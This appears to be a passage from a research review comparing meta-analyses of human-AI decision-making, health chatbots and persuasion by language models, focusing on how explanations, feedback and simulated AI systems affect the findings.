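In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, augmentation averaged 0.62 when the AI explained its output and 0.65 when it did not. These averages are precise enough that explanations probably did not increase augmentation by more than about 0.15, at least in the experiments of that period. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers pay less attention to explanations. Two years later, they found significantly more augmentation when the AI gave an explanation, but reported no such result for synergy.

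Leaving out the simulated AIs probably doesn't explain the change, because explanations would have had to do implausibly large harm with those AIs. If explanations had raised augmentation by 0.2 with the working models in the 2024 analysis, they would have had to lower it by about 1.1 with the simulated AIs to bring the overall difference down to −0.03. This calculation assumes that simulated AIs were equally common among experiments with and without explanations.

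A change in the explanations seems more likely. An older classifier might highlight the words that counted most towards its verdict, whereas a language model can write out an argument and supply a fact that the user did not know. Such an argument may also make people follow the advice more often. If the AI is more accurate than the person, even somebody who can't tell good advice from bad does better by following it more often. This raises augmentation but can't make the person more accurate than the AI, which would fit a benefit that appears for augmentation and not for synergy.

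What participants could learn about the AI may matter too. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and recorded whether participants were told the right answer after each case. Only ten papers included such feedback.

| Experiments in which the AI gave explanations | Effects | Human-AI synergy (95% interval) |
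|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the right answers | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Participants did not learn the right answers | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. If they are right, the 2024 average for explanations could have included a benefit in a few experiments that was outweighed by losses in the many that gave no feedback. The average would improve if more of the recent experiments let people check the answers, for example by running code the AI wrote.

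This explanation is plausible but untested. None of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally, and the positive estimate comes from only 24 effects. That estimate also concerns synergy, while the new result concerns augmentation. But if Berger and colleagues are right, simulated studies could mislead however realistic the AI is. Researchers who script the advice can easily show participants the right answers, which users of a real chatbot often never see. An AI's explanation that helped in the experiment might then be useless or harmful in ordinary use.

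The new result could also be partly due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many moderators without correcting for the number of tests. If they ran 20 tests and none of the moderators mattered, the probability of at least one *p*-value as low as 0.002 would be about 4 percent, so chance alone is not a very convincing explanation. Mistakes in classifying the experiments are harder to rule out. An AI agent decided whether each system had given an explanation, which is often debatable with a chatbot because almost any long answer contains some reasons. A second agent checked 30 papers and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but Vaccaro and colleagues say larger audits are needed, including checks of how the agents coded the moderators.

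The two analyses also cover different tasks. The search for the new one started partly from reviews of education, programming, medicine and creative work, and an explanation may be more useful to a student than to a crowd worker judging photographs. Testing each moderator separately can't distinguish this reason from the others. Researchers could distinguish them by giving people the same live model with or without explanations, and with or without the right answers afterwards.

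### Health chatbots, real and simulated

Meta-analyses of trust and persuasion rarely compare real and simulated systems directly. *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It pooled 25 experiments, with 4,525 participants, that tested whether health chatbots do better when they have social skills such as empathy, humour or small talk. Some participants saw screenshots or recordings of a conversation, others talked to a wizard (a person secretly playing the chatbot), and others used a real chatbot.

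Giving a chatbot social skills improved people's opinion of it (*g* = 0.45) and their psychological outcomes (*g* = 0.49). The effects on how much people used or meant to use the chatbot (*g* = 0.11) and on their health (*g* = 0.18) were not significant. Qin and colleagues found that the effects did not depend on whether the chatbot was recorded, operated by a hidden person, or real.

This result is encouraging for researchers comparing two designs, since unrealistic features that affect both equally cancel out. It does not show that people trust a recorded chatbot as much as a real one. The comparison is also too imprecise to rule out large differences between the methods. With all the experiments pooled, the effect on people's opinions has a 95 percent interval of about ±0.2. If the experiments were split evenly among the three methods, the interval for the difference between two methods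 would be about ±0.5, which is larger than the effect itself. The search ended in December 2023, so it missed most experiments with language models.

How a system is simulated can also affect the result by limiting what researchers can measure. People who read about an imaginary chatbot can say whether they would follow its advice, but they can't follow it. Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 experiments and found that AI was less effective than people at changing what participants said they intended to do, but not significantly different at changing what they did. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, found a similar split in 327 studies of customers. People tended to judge robots, chatbots and algorithms less favourably than human staff, but chose them and bought from them about as readily.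 This agrees with the pattern Zhou and colleagues found for perceived competence and reliance. Simulated studies that mostly collect opinions could therefore make people look more averse to AI than live studies that record behaviour, even if the participants would have reacted identically to both systems.

### Fixed messages and conversations in a small sample

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared persuasion by language models with persuasion by people. It found only seven suitable studies, which gave 12 effects. The average difference was close to zero (*g* = 0.02). The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result predates the systems that beat champion debaters.

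A model wrote the text in every study Hölbling and colleagues pooled, so they did not compare real models with simulated ones. They did compare single messages with conversations. Format alone made no significant difference, with single messages only 0.05 behind conversations. When they also accounted for the model and topic, single messages were 0.49 behind, a highly significant difference.

The larger figure is weakly supported. The combined analysis estimated six quantities from 12 effects, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may fit chance patterns in the data. The analysis also includes no two effects that differ only in format. All the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 effects came from single messages and all the Claude effects from conversations. Only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, but its messages were about health and its conversations were about politics. The comparison therefore depends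 on assuming that the effects of model, topic and format add up without interacting. The British experiments in which the same model wrote a message or held a conversation are much better evidence.

A repeat of this meta-analysis shows how much the choice of studies can matter. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) gave nearly the same question to a system of AI agents, which searched for studies and calculated the average. The system included five of the seven original studies and three others. It included one of those three by mistake, because that study measured which messages people preferred rather than whether the messages persuaded them. The average rose from 0.02 to 0.14, this time significantly in favour of language models.

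Taherinezhad and colleagues call the two results broadly similar and attribute the difference mainly to which studies the system found. How the system read the studies may also have contributed, since the two analyses' values for the seven effects they shared had a correlation of only 0.69. The average moved by 0.12 without any change in how researchers had simulated the AI. That is more than half of the 0.22 advantage that simulated AIs had over deep learning models in the 2024 analysis of augmentation, so another team with slightly different rules for choosing studies might have found a much smaller gap or a larger one.
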